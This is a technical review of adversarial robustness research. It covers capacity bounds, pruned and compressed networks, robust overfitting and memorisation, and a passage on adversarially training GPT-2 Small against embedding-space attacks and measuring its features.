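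Having enough parameters is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in robustness because of their features. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied networks with a random, fixed first layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. For many activation functions, these networks remain easy to attack at any size if the data has enough dimensions. A linear approximation to a trainable two-layer network that uses a symmetric activation function is about as robust as the law allows.

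A second theorem by Shmalo comes closest to counting features. Each ReLU unit gives the network's function a kink along the flat boundary where the unit switches on. Shmalo proved that a two-layer network with k distinct kinks has an L of at least about √(n/k), and that duplicate units don't lower this bound. For 60,000 noisy points, an L of 28 requires about 77 distinct kinks and an L of 1 requires about 60,000. But more kinks don't necessarily mean more features, because ten units that respond to the same feature direction at ten different thresholds produce ten kinks.

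Nakkiran's tasks can illustrate how capacity might determine whether a network gains or loses features. This is an interpretation, because Nakkiran proved results about classifiers, not about what networks learn.

In the example with 100,000 measurements, a network with too few parameters to round them can only add some of them up. Without attacks, it should use them all. Under attack, a single measurement is right 51% of the time, because a change of 0.5 cannot reverse it, but the sum of two gives the right answer only if both are correct, which happens 26% of the time. The network therefore does best by keeping one measurement and discarding the other 99,999. A network with enough parameters to round the measurements keeps all of them.

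In the task with the hidden function, adversarial training can increase the number of features a network uses. Suppose there are ten bits and g is a random table of 1,024 answers. An ordinary network needs only one feature, the small number that reveals the answer. Adversarial training makes that feature useless. A network with enough parameters to store the table can then learn to use all ten bits, so it goes from one feature to at least ten. Under the same task and attack, a network with far too few parameters to store the table gets little help from the bits and may end up with almost no features.

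This resembles the abundance and scarcity regimes of Bereska and colleagues, but it assumes that training finds the best solution, which may often be false. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes adversarial training on data with simple and complex features. When the attack budget was small enough for the simple features to withstand, the networks relied on several of them and ignored the complex ones. With a larger budget, a robust classifier would have needed both kinds, but training failed and the networks did no better than guessing. A network with enough capacity to add features may therefore still not learn them.

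The parameter counts don't match the law either. In the experiments by Bereska and colleagues, single-layer networks on MNIST switched from losing features to gaining them between 32 and 128 hidden units, which is about 25,000 to 102,000 parameters with ten classes. The law's threshold of nd is 47 million, or 900,000 if the effective dimension is 15. So the direction of the change in those networks probably doesn't depend on whether they can fit noisy labels smoothly.

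The law also depends on the number of training points, while Bereska and colleagues varied the number of classes. More classes do not raise the bound, and in the version by Das and colleagues it weakens as the number of outputs grows. However, MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so going from two classes to ten while using every image also raises n from about 12,000 to 60,000. Some of the apparent effect of task difficulty could therefore come from having more images to fit. Changing the number of classes while keeping the number of training images fixed would separate the two.

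## Small, pruned and compact networks under adversarial training

The law of robustness and related theorems limit what a network of a given size can represent. They don't establish whether training will find a robust solution when the network can represent one. Experiments on small and pruned networks help separate these two questions. These experiments vary the number of filters or weights, so they test how compressible the weights are and don't directly measure how many features a network represents.

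### Small networks that learn nothing

Mądry and colleagues started their capacity experiment with a digit classifier that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but when trained against PGD with a budget of 0.3, they gave the same answer for every image. No attack could change that answer, so these networks were robust but useless as classifiers.

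*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used the same layer sizes and budget. After ordinary training, the smallest network was 98.25% accurate on clean digits and 0% accurate under attack. After adversarial training, it was 11.35% accurate on both. Ones make up exactly the same share of the test digits, so the network had presumably learned to call every image a one. Doubling the width didn't help. At four times the starting width, adversarial training gave 98.15% accuracy on clean digits and 91.38% under attack. That network's fully connected layers had about 203,000 weights, compared with about 13,000 in the smallest network.

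On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with one ten times as wide. After adversarial training, the wider network was 7.9 points more accurate on clean images but only 2.1 points more accurate under attack. Its average loss on attacked training images was 0.02, compared with 1.11 for the narrower network, so it fitted those images far better, with little gain in robustness on new ones.

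*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) presents a replication using 26 small convolutional networks with about 10,000 to a million parameters. Larger networks generally had a higher average of clean and attacked accuracy, up to a point. The trend weakened but remained when Borji divided by clean accuracy. However, all 26 networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the study doesn't test whether small networks fail under adversarial training.

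The effect of network size alone on robustness is also uncertain. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which treats the search for an adversarial example as a separate optimisation problem. Wider networks seemed to have smaller gradients, which can hinder a gradient-based attack even when adversarial examples still exist. Borji used only gradient-based attacks.

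### Pruning a large network to the same size

Ye and colleagues also trained large networks adversarially while gradually pruning them. Their method trains one set of weights to resist attacks and keeps a copy in which all but the largest filters are zero. A penalty pulls the trained weights towards the copy, which the method updates after each round of training. The surviving filters can adapt to the loss of the others over 30 rounds.

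The table compares small networks trained from scratch with networks pruned from width 8 to the same size. Width 1 is the smallest version of each architecture. LeNet is a simple convolutional network, and the ResNet at width 16 is a standard ResNet-18. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under attack.

| Task and final size | Small from the start | Pruned from width 8 |
|---|---|---|
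| MNIST, LeNet, width 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet, width 1 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 52.27 / 31.91 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet, width 2 | 55.03 / 33.29 | 62.22 / 35.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, width 1 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.52 / 38.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, width 2 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 73.36 / 43.17 |

The first row is the most informative. The smallest digit classifier is large enough to store a robust solution, because pruning produced one of that size, but adversarial training from scratch doesn't reliably find one. Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to the small network's limited capacity, which is right only if "capacity" includes what a network needs to learn.

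Ye and colleagues tried to get the smallest network to train using seven ways of choosing its starting weights and several training procedures, running each combination ten times. Only two combinations succeeded, each in one run out of ten, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned one. Training usually stalled with the network giving the same answer for every input. They describe this as a saddle point, where the loss is locally flat but not at a minimum, and suggest that larger networks get stuck less often because their extra parameters make good solutions easier to reach.

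Another possibility was that pruning works by picking out a lucky set of starting weights, as the lottery ticket hypothesis proposes for ordinary training. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving small networks starting weights inherited from larger ones. At width 1, this failed with all four larger networks. At width 2, it worked with weights from width 8 but not from width 4 or 16, which looks more like luck than a dependable effect. So the pruned networks apparently benefited from what the large network had learned.

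Where small networks could learn at all, pruning added a modest 0.7 to 3.6 points of accuracy under attack (last three rows of the table). Capacity mattered more for photographs than for digits. The width-8 ResNet was 47.28% accurate under attack before pruning, about nine points better than its width-1 version, while the digit classifier lost just over one point. All these figures may be slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues used test images to choose which stage of training to report.

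These failures make it more plausible that some of Bereska and colleagues' narrowest digit classifiers lost features because training stalled. Counting effective features in a network pruned to the same width would help test this. If it had many more than a network trained from scratch, narrow width could not explain the difference.

### When a few directions dominate

Robust networks are hard to prune. Ye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained VGG-16 had fewer weights near zero than an ordinary one. Deleting individual weights did the least damage and deleting whole filters did the most. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes evidence that naive compression may reduce robustness, but that methods that take robustness into account can preserve it.

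*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A layer is easy to compress if a few of its neurons, or a few directions of its weight matrix W, account for most of its weight. An attacker can then target those few neurons or directions. For directions, the relevant quantities are W's singular values, the factors by which the layer stretches its input along different perpendicular directions. The largest, written ‖W‖₂, is the most the layer can magnify a small change in its input.

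Suppose W has h singular values and the k largest make up all but a share r of their sum. Let the k-th be (1 − s) times the largest, so that s measures how unequal these k are. Then

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − r)/(1 − s)] · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖_F is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The proof is short. Each of the top k values is at least (1 − s)‖W‖₂, so together they add up to at least k(1 − s)‖W‖₂. They also add up to (1 − r) times the total, which can't exceed √h · ‖W‖_F.

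For example, a layer with 100 singular values of 1 has an overall size of 10 and stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most 1. If we concentrate the same overall size in four directions, each has a singular value of 5, so an attacker's change of length 0.1 can become 0.5. The bound gives 1 for the first layer, which is exact, but 25 for the second, which is five times the true value. A rising upper bound doesn't by itself prove that a network is more vulnerable, though Barsbey and colleagues also derived lower bounds with similar implications.

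The bound for a whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, corrected for how well the strong directions of each layer line up with those of the next. With two classes, the increase in loss under attack is at most this corrected product times the attack budget and the size of the final layer's weights. When the rank of a small network was varied, the bound and the measured increase had a correlation of 0.947.

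Their experiments also support the mechanism. As they made a digit classifier's weights more concentrated while holding the weights' overall size fixed, attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions and moved the hidden representation further. In another test, they either concentrated the weights at a fixed overall size or increased the overall size without encouraging concentration. Both changes made ordinary attacks more effective, but only concentration made the networks vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single change fools the network on many images. One would expect this if the same few directions are weak points for every input.

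Adversarial training raised robustness overall but left the relative harm from concentration about the same. This is consistent with the benefits of pruning that Ye and colleagues found, because Barsbey and colleagues mainly compared networks of the same width before pruning, whereas Ye and colleagues compared small networks that had reached the same size by different routes. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the concentrated network never matched the unpruned ordinary one, but it kept much more of its accuracy than the ordinary one did as they removed filters.

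Keeping only a few directions need not harm robustness if the layer doesn't stretch any of them too much. In the example, if we deleted 96 directions and left the other four at 1, the largest stretch would still be 1. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness Under Adversarial Attacks*, take a related approach by controlling the ratio between each layer's largest and smallest remaining singular values. They report compressing networks by over 94% while matching or exceeding the uncompressed networks' accuracy under attack. A low number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to robustness unless we also know how much the layer amplifies each one.

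### Using too little of the evidence

Compression can also mean that a classifier bases its decisions on only a small part of each input. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes networks easy to attack, developing a hypothesis from *Trust but Verify* (2019). The argument seems to conflict with the view that robust networks have fewer features.

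Their simplest example has d random points in d dimensions, each with its own class. With d = 784, each point has a length of about 28 and any two are about 40 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any change up to a length of about 20. A linear network can also fit these points by giving each class a score of 1 at its own point and 0 at the other 783. The score at a class's point then comes entirely from the part of that point at right angles to all the others, which typically has a length of around 1. An attacker can erase that part with a change of about the same length. In general, the network withstands only about 1/√d of the change that the best classifier can.

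The linear network in this example is fragile because its scores have to be exactly 0 or 1 at the training points, not because it lacks capacity. A linear network with constants could be as robust as the best classifier, which picks the nearest point xᵢ. This is the same as picking the class with the highest value of xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖²/2, which takes one weight per input dimension and one constant for each class.

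In a second task, each point is a random mixture of d hidden values of +1 or −1, and the label is the last of these values. Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden units on all 4,096 points for d = 12. Of 50 runs, 20 reached perfect training accuracy, and 18 of those learned roughly the direction the theory predicts. An attacker could fool these 18 networks with a change that was, on average, 36% as large as the best classifier can withstand, close to the predicted 33%. In this task, the best classifier does need a more complicated rule, because it has to find the nearest of 4,096 points.

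Whether this conflicts with the case for fewer features depends on whether one counts input measurements or internal features. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in each of 100 measurements. A classifier that reads one measurement fails after an ℓ2 change of 0.5, while one that adds up all 100 withstands changes of up to 5. The second classifier's hidden layer may still need only one direction, for the sum. It could therefore be more robust in the way Gao and colleagues describe without having more internal features or any interference between them.

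The norm matters too, because under ℓ∞ attacks both classifiers fail at the same budget, 0.5. Using fewer inputs can even help against such attacks. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue) compares ordinary principal components with sparse ones, which each use only some of the pixels. An attack can shift the output of a component of length 1 by up to 28 times the ℓ∞ budget if the component is spread evenly over 784 pixels, but by only 7 times if it is spread evenly over 49. The sparse component is the better choice if those 49 pixels contain enough of the signal.

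Gao and colleagues also dispute the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because a non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one. In the example with 784 points, the small part that the network uses is fragile on its own, but the best classifier uses the whole point it belongs to. Removing that part from the data would remove part of a robust feature. This is a good reason not to assume that adversarial training simply deletes non-robust features. But "root cause" is too strong, because these theorems describe networks that fit clean data and don't establish whether adversarial training makes a network use more of the evidence.

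### Adding capacity where training needs it

If small networks have trouble learning and large ones waste weights, one could start small and add capacity during training. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each of the network's eight blocks starts with a quarter of its usual internal width. At regular intervals, the method measures how many linear dimensions each block's output uses on attacked images, divides that number by the block's internal width, and widens the block with the highest ratio. The new channels start with output weights of zero, so they don't disturb what the network has already learned.

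The dimension measure is the exponential of an entropy, like F, but it uses the shares of the singular values rather than the activity of SAE features. GRAPE also adds a stabilising penalty on solutions whose loss rises sharply when the weights change slightly. The table shows the separate effects of the penalty and the growth at nearly equal compute.

| Training method | Parameters, relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
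|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, fixed size | 1.000 | 82.74 | 51.70 |
| Guided growth only | 0.748 | 82.82 | 53.28 |
| Penalty only, fixed size | 1.000 | 81.71 | 56.05 |
| Penalty and growth in a fixed order | 1.000 | 82.51 | 56.52 |
| GRAPE (penalty and guided growth) | 0.786 | 82.43 | 56.94 |

GRAPE's main result is a gain of 5.2 points under attack with 21.4% fewer parameters. The penalty alone accounts for 4.35 points. Growing the network in a fixed order adds 0.47, and choosing where to grow adds another 0.42. Both of these gains are small enough to be noise between training runs. The smaller parameter count is stronger evidence for guided growth, although it comes from one architecture and one dataset.

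The stages of a ResNet-18 take roughly equal amounts of computation, but the later ones have far more weights. A network that uses the same amount of computation with a fifth fewer parameters must therefore have relatively wider early blocks and narrower late ones. This fits the finding by Bereska and colleagues that adversarial training removed features from ResNet-18's early layers and added them in its late ones, if the early layers lost features because they were too narrow. But these early losses shrank when they narrowed the whole network, which is hard to explain by a shortage of width.

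## Robust overfitting: when spare capacity stores training examples

When Mądry and colleagues widened a ResNet, it fit attacked training images almost perfectly but was little more robust on new ones. Networks with spare capacity may use some of it to store individual training images. If so, some of the extra features that Bereska and colleagues found in wide robust networks could be records of the training set rather than defences that work on new images.

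### Robustness peaks early and then falls

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a Wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet, against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

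Robust overfitting occurred on every dataset tested. The table gives percentage accuracies for ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Under attack, best | Under attack, final | Clean, at the best point | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
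| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

In the first three rows, clean accuracy rose slightly while robustness fell, so anyone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Rice and colleagues got them by continuing to train networks that another team had released, and the results fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch.

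Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but didn't prevent the fall. Early stopping, which means saving the network as it was at its most robust epoch, did work. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using 1,000 training images they had set aside, rather than the test images. A ResNet-18 chosen this way was 53.1% accurate under attack, compared with 53.3% when they chose with the test set. Weight penalties and two common ways of altering the training images did worse, with accuracies of 45% to 51% at the end of training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES and other newer methods, so much of their apparent advantage had come from when researchers stopped training.

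Wider networks were generally more robust, both at their best point in training and at the end, but at every width robustness fell substantially between the two. Extra width therefore helps with new images, even in a network that has overfitted, as well as providing room for memorising.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how much a network can memorise by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on these labels with TRADES, even under attack, but failed to learn them with standard adversarial training. Changing the architecture, optimiser, attack steps or budget didn't fix that failure.

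Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. A lack of capacity can't explain it, since TRADES succeeded with the same architecture. Suppose that moving an input by a distance ε changes the gradient of the loss by at most εK, so that the gradients on attacked and clean inputs differ by no more than that. When the weights change slightly, the attack may find a quite different worst case, so the gradient can change by up to 2εK more than it would on clean images.

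That is only an upper limit, but Dong and colleagues' measurements agree with it. Under standard adversarial training, small changes to the weights changed the gradient abruptly, and the gradient directions for the same images were less similar from one epoch to the next. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, so the network can memorise the labels of those images first and later extend them to the attacked versions. When Dong and colleagues started standard adversarial training on clean images and gradually shifted the training loss to attacked ones, the network learned the random labels too.

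The experiment also casts doubt on some measures of simplicity. Dong and colleagues compared four measures of a network's complexity, including the size of its weights and how sharply its loss curves as the input changes. On three of them, networks that had memorised random labels could score as simpler than networks that had learned the real classes.

Dong and colleagues suggest that some real labels behave as if they were noisy. An image of a cat that already looks a little like a dog may, after the worst allowed change, no longer justify a confident "cat" label. Training still requires full confidence, which the network can reach only by memorising the image. Two observations support this. Robust overfitting didn't occur when the attack budget was small, and two networks trained from different random weights largely agreed on which images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85. *Regularizing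 Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) similarly concludes that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorisation, and that these examples become harder to learn as the budget grows.

Dong and colleagues then tried to prevent the memorisation by keeping a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalising departures from it. This allows predictions for hard images to stay low-confidence. In a ResNet-18, the method cut the fall in accuracy under attack from 7.7 points to 1.0 and raised the peak from 52.6% to 55.8%. This is decent evidence that overconfidence on hard images contributes to robust overfitting. It doesn't show that noisy labels are the whole cause, because other methods that smooth the labels or the weights reduced the fall about as much.

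### How a network can be robust only near its training images

It may seem odd that a network can memorise its training set under attack and still classify new clean images well. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, give a simple construction that does both. It starts with an ordinary classifier g, which is accurate on clean images but easy to attack, and adds an exception around every training image xᵢ with label yᵢ:

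f(x) = yᵢ if x is within the attack budget of some xᵢ, and g(x) otherwise

No attack on a training image can succeed, because every allowed change stays inside that image's exception. A new image almost always lies outside all the exceptions, so f gives the same answer as g. On new images, g is usually right when the image is clean but often wrong when it has been attacked.

Storing the exceptions takes relatively few parameters. Like the bumps in Bubeck and Sellke's model, they need about nd parameters for n training images of d pixel values, ignoring logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so this is about 154 million parameters. Robustness on new images can require far more. Li and Li extended the earlier exponential lower bound from classes separated by a flat boundary to classes that a network of moderate size can separate.

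Real networks need fewer parameters than this construction suggests. Li and Li adversarially trained Wide ResNets of four widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Accuracy on attacked training images was 64.2% at the smallest width, 79.8% at twice that width, 97.4% at five times and 99.6% at ten times. The widest network probably had about 46 million parameters, well below the construction's 154 million. Width strongly affects how much of the training set a network can fit under attack, which matters when comparing feature counts across widths.

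The construction shows that a memorising network exists but not that training would produce it. Li and Li also proved that training does produce one in a simplified task. Each image has several patches. One contains a signal that points one way for the first class and the opposite way for the second, and the rest contain noise that differs from image to image. During training, the attacker can weaken the signal but not quite erase it.

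For example, suppose the signal has a strength of 10, the attacker can remove 9.9 of it, and each detector in the network cubes its input. A detector with a weight of 0.1 on the signal outputs (0.1 × 10)³ = 1 on a clean image and (0.1 × 0.1)³, or one millionth, on an attacked one.

Training goes through three stages:

1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify clean images.
2. The signal's weight almost stops growing. Clean images are already right, so they add little to the gradient, and attacked images contain too little signal to add much either.
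3. The network lowers its remaining loss by learning the noise in each training image, which the attacker leaves alone.

The network makes almost no errors on clean test images or attacked training images, but it misclassifies at least about half of attacked test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result for training sets in which only a small share of the images have no learnable signal.

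This failure happens because memorising noise lowers the loss faster than learning the signal does, not because the network lacks capacity. The attacker never reverses the signal, so a classifier that used only the signal's direction would be perfectly robust and need very few parameters.

Li and Li's simulation of this task is weaker evidence than the proof. The trained network was 100% accurate on attacked training images, 98.5% on clean test images and 17.5% on attacked test images. But the printed attack budget and signal strength are both 10, which would let an attacker erase the signal completely. No classifier could then do better than guessing on new attacked images, so the low test accuracy doesn't show that the network missed a robust rule.

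### Features for data points and features for patterns

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied how a layer represents memorised training examples, using the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Their network had two hidden neurons, and its inputs had 10,000 possible features, each present in 0.1% of inputs. They trained it repeatedly on the same T inputs, whereas the earlier experiments had generated new inputs throughout training.

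When T was small, the directions of the 10,000 features had no apparent pattern, but the hidden representations of the training inputs sat at the corners of a regular polygon, with one corner for each input. The network was treating each input as a feature, which Henighan and colleagues call a "single data point feature". When T was large, the network instead represented five of the real features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the others. These "generalizing features" also work on new inputs. At intermediate values of T, the arrangement was irregular, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell.

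Single training inputs are well suited to superposition because a network processes them one at a time, so their directions can overlap without being active together. A memorising network can therefore have a high feature count. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores eight training inputs as an octagon. An ideal SAE fitted to those inputs would find eight equally used directions, so F = 8 and ψ = 4. The pentagon of real features has only F = 5 and ψ = 2.5, so the memorising network would look richer even though it has learned nothing general.

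Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and looked for what determines which of the two kinds of feature a network learns. In networks with two hidden neurons, generalizing features appeared once the dataset contained each feature about ten times, however rare the features were. If each feature is present in 0.1% of inputs, that takes about 10,000 inputs. The change occurred at about 5,000 inputs in the original experiment and about 20,000 in Jermyn's replication, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Networks with more hidden neurons followed the rule less closely.

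A network can also contain both kinds of feature. When one input appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network represented it at one corner of the pentagon, in place of one of the five generalizing features. A real network trained for 200 epochs could likewise have mostly general features and some that encode particular hard images. None of these toy networks was exposed to attacks, so they show what memorized features can look like but not how common they are after adversarial training.

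### What more data changes

If robust overfitting comes from memorising a limited set of images, more images should reduce it. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. They no longer saw severe robust overfitting, although accuracy under attack fluctuated widely near the end of training. Combined with early stopping, the extra images raised a ResNet-18's best accuracy under attack from 53.3% to 59.8%.

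Later work replaced collected images with synthetic ones from image generators. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise. They fitted the resulting loss with a formula of this form:

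L = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. With good images, the formula implies that p and n should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much compute, the best network has about 9 times as many parameters and trains on about 11 times as many images. With the worst generator, a simpler version of the analysis gives about 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the images, because more poor images add little. Overfitting also began sooner on poor images.

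By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. It had 267 million parameters and was 70.7% accurate under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%, a record at the time. Adding capacity without adding data is evidently a poor way to improve robustness, even for networks that are far from memorising their training set.

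The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this limit to the attacks, some of which change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and on average they misclassified about 36%. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The match may be partly luck, since it relies on three people and on a formula extended far beyond the experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹.

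*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses an image generator's internal representations as an extra training signal, in addition to its images. This raised the accuracy of a smaller network, a Wide ResNet, under AutoAttack from 67.3% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.7% to 36.3% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also rose, to 93.2% and 69.9%. Rice and colleagues used a network of the same depth and width, and without extra data its accuracy peaked at 56.8% against a weaker attack. Training methods have also improved since then, but a gain of more than ten points at the same size suggests that the earlier network's capacity wasn't the main limit.

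### Were the extra features in ResNet-18 memorised?

Bereska and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting with the same schedule, starting learning rate, batch size and number of attack steps. Bereska and colleagues mention early stopping only for the SAEs, so they presumably counted the classifiers' features at the end of training. This suggests that their robust ResNet-18s had overfitted, and that the growth in late-layer features, up to fourfold, includes some memorisation. They don't report counts from earlier in training that could confirm this, nor do they state the attack budget for CIFAR-10. A small budget might not have caused overfitting.

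Memorisation would produce the same trend with width that the capacity explanation predicts. Wide networks can fit far more of the attacked training set than narrow ones, so they would gain more memorised features, which narrowing the network would remove. Another result from Bereska and colleagues shows that F can respond to memorisation. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. F was high while the network memorised those pairs and dropped sharply when it began to answer unseen pairs correctly. That was a single run on a simple task, without attacks.

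But there is good reason to doubt that memorisation explains most of the growth. Bereska and colleagues collected the activations for their SAEs from test images, so a feature that responded to only one training image would never activate and would add nothing to F. Memorised features could still raise F if they responded weakly to unrelated images. In Li and Li's task, a detector tuned to the noise in one training image also responds to other noise, typically about 1/√d as strongly for a patch of d values, or 10% for d = 100. Many such weak responses could add up, but it would be surprising if they accounted for a fourfold increase. Memorisation also doesn't explain why early layers lost features.

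The most direct check is to count features twice in the same training run, once when the network is most robust on held-out images and once at the end. If F has already quadrupled by the first count, most of the new features probably reflect general structure. If most of the growth comes later, while robustness on held-out images is falling, memorisation is the more likely cause. Counting features on both training and held-out images would make the check more sensitive, because memorised features should be more active on the training images.

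The first count would come soon after a drop in the learning rate, when the weights are still settling, and that alone could change F. Measuring an ordinary network at the same two epochs would show how large this effect is, as would measuring a network trained with the method from Dong and colleagues, which runs to the end of the schedule with little overfitting. Another test would be to train a wide ResNet-18 on synthetic images that it sees only once. If its late layers still gained features under adversarial training, memorising individual images could hardly be the reason.

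## A small language model trained to resist attacks

Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small on a single pass through a large body of text, with and without attacks, and measured its features and circuits. With 124 million parameters, the model is tiny by current standards, but researchers have studied its circuits more often than those of any other language model.

### Seven copies of one model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can't change a token slightly, but can slightly change its embedding, the list of 768 numbers the model looks up for it. Elimadi attacked the embeddings with ten steps of PGD, much as some safety training for chat models does. The attack budget ε was a fraction of the average embedding's length.

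Every copy of the model started from the released weights and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. A standard copy minimised the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Six robust copies minimised a mixture:

loss = (1 − w) · loss on clean text + w · loss on attacked text

The robust copies combined budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10 with weights w of 0.2 and 0.5. Since only the attacks differed, neither the data nor the extra training can explain differences between them and the standard copies.

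Training against one-step attacks can give false robustness, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers. A model that Elimadi trained from scratch against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step attack. For the main experiment, Elimadi checked whether each of the six robust copies had losses under one-step and ten-step attacks that differed by no more than 0.10. Four passed. Passing this check rules out the worst kind of false robustness, but Elimadi used no attack stronger than the one in training.

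The most robust copy had the largest budget and the larger weight. Attacks raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard copy. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so an attack typically divided that probability by 1.4 in the robust copy and by 5.2 in the standard one.

### A task that both models can do

Comparing two models' circuits is only fair if both models can still do the task. Elimadi used a name-completion task called indirect object identification, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task's score is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". On 1,000 such prompts, the standard copy scored the right name higher 99.6%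 of the time, and the most robust copy did so 99.4% of the time.

This match is close, but it is not a strict test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small is only 79.7% accurate on the task, possibly because it uses stricter scoring. Accuracy near 100% also reveals little about how strongly a model prefers the right name, since logit differences of 2 and 4 both count as correct. Elimadi does not report the average logit difference for either copy, although the circuit results depend on it.

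### Three signs of simpler activations

Elimadi trained SAEs on the activations entering block 8 of the model's 12 blocks. Each SAE had 12,288 directions and used an average of 32 per token. The mean squared reconstruction error was 1.129 for the most robust copy and 1.160 for the standard one. The difference was only 2.7%, but it was consistent across three SAEs for each copy. When Elimadi rescaled all activations to the same length, the gap grew to about 12%, so larger activations in the standard copy don't explain it.

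As with Gorton and Lewis's image classifiers, a lower error could mean less superposition or just less detail to reconstruct. The error also didn't track robustness closely. Two of the robust copies were almost equally robust, but the drop in error from the standard copy was three times as large for one as for the other.

The number of active features fell further. Elimadi counted every SAE feature that was active at a name or at the final token in at least one prompt, and found 1,612 in the standard copy and 1,196 in the most robust one, a drop of 26%. Unlike F, this count gives rare and common features equal weight. It doesn't establish that the robust copy has fewer features overall, because both SAEs had the same number of directions, and nearly all of them were in use somewhere in the text.

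The third measure needs no SAE. In many networks the variance λᵢ along the i-th principal component roughly follows a power law:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−a)

A larger exponent a means that the variance falls faster, so fewer directions account for most of it. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) had already used this exponent to study whether networks become more robust to attacks if training pushes it towards 1, the value found in brain recordings. In Elimadi's models, the exponent's average across layers rose from 0.923 in the standard copy to 0.987 in the most robust one. By the fitted law, the 100th direction had 11.9% as much variance as the 10th in the standard copy and 10.3% as much in the most robust one.

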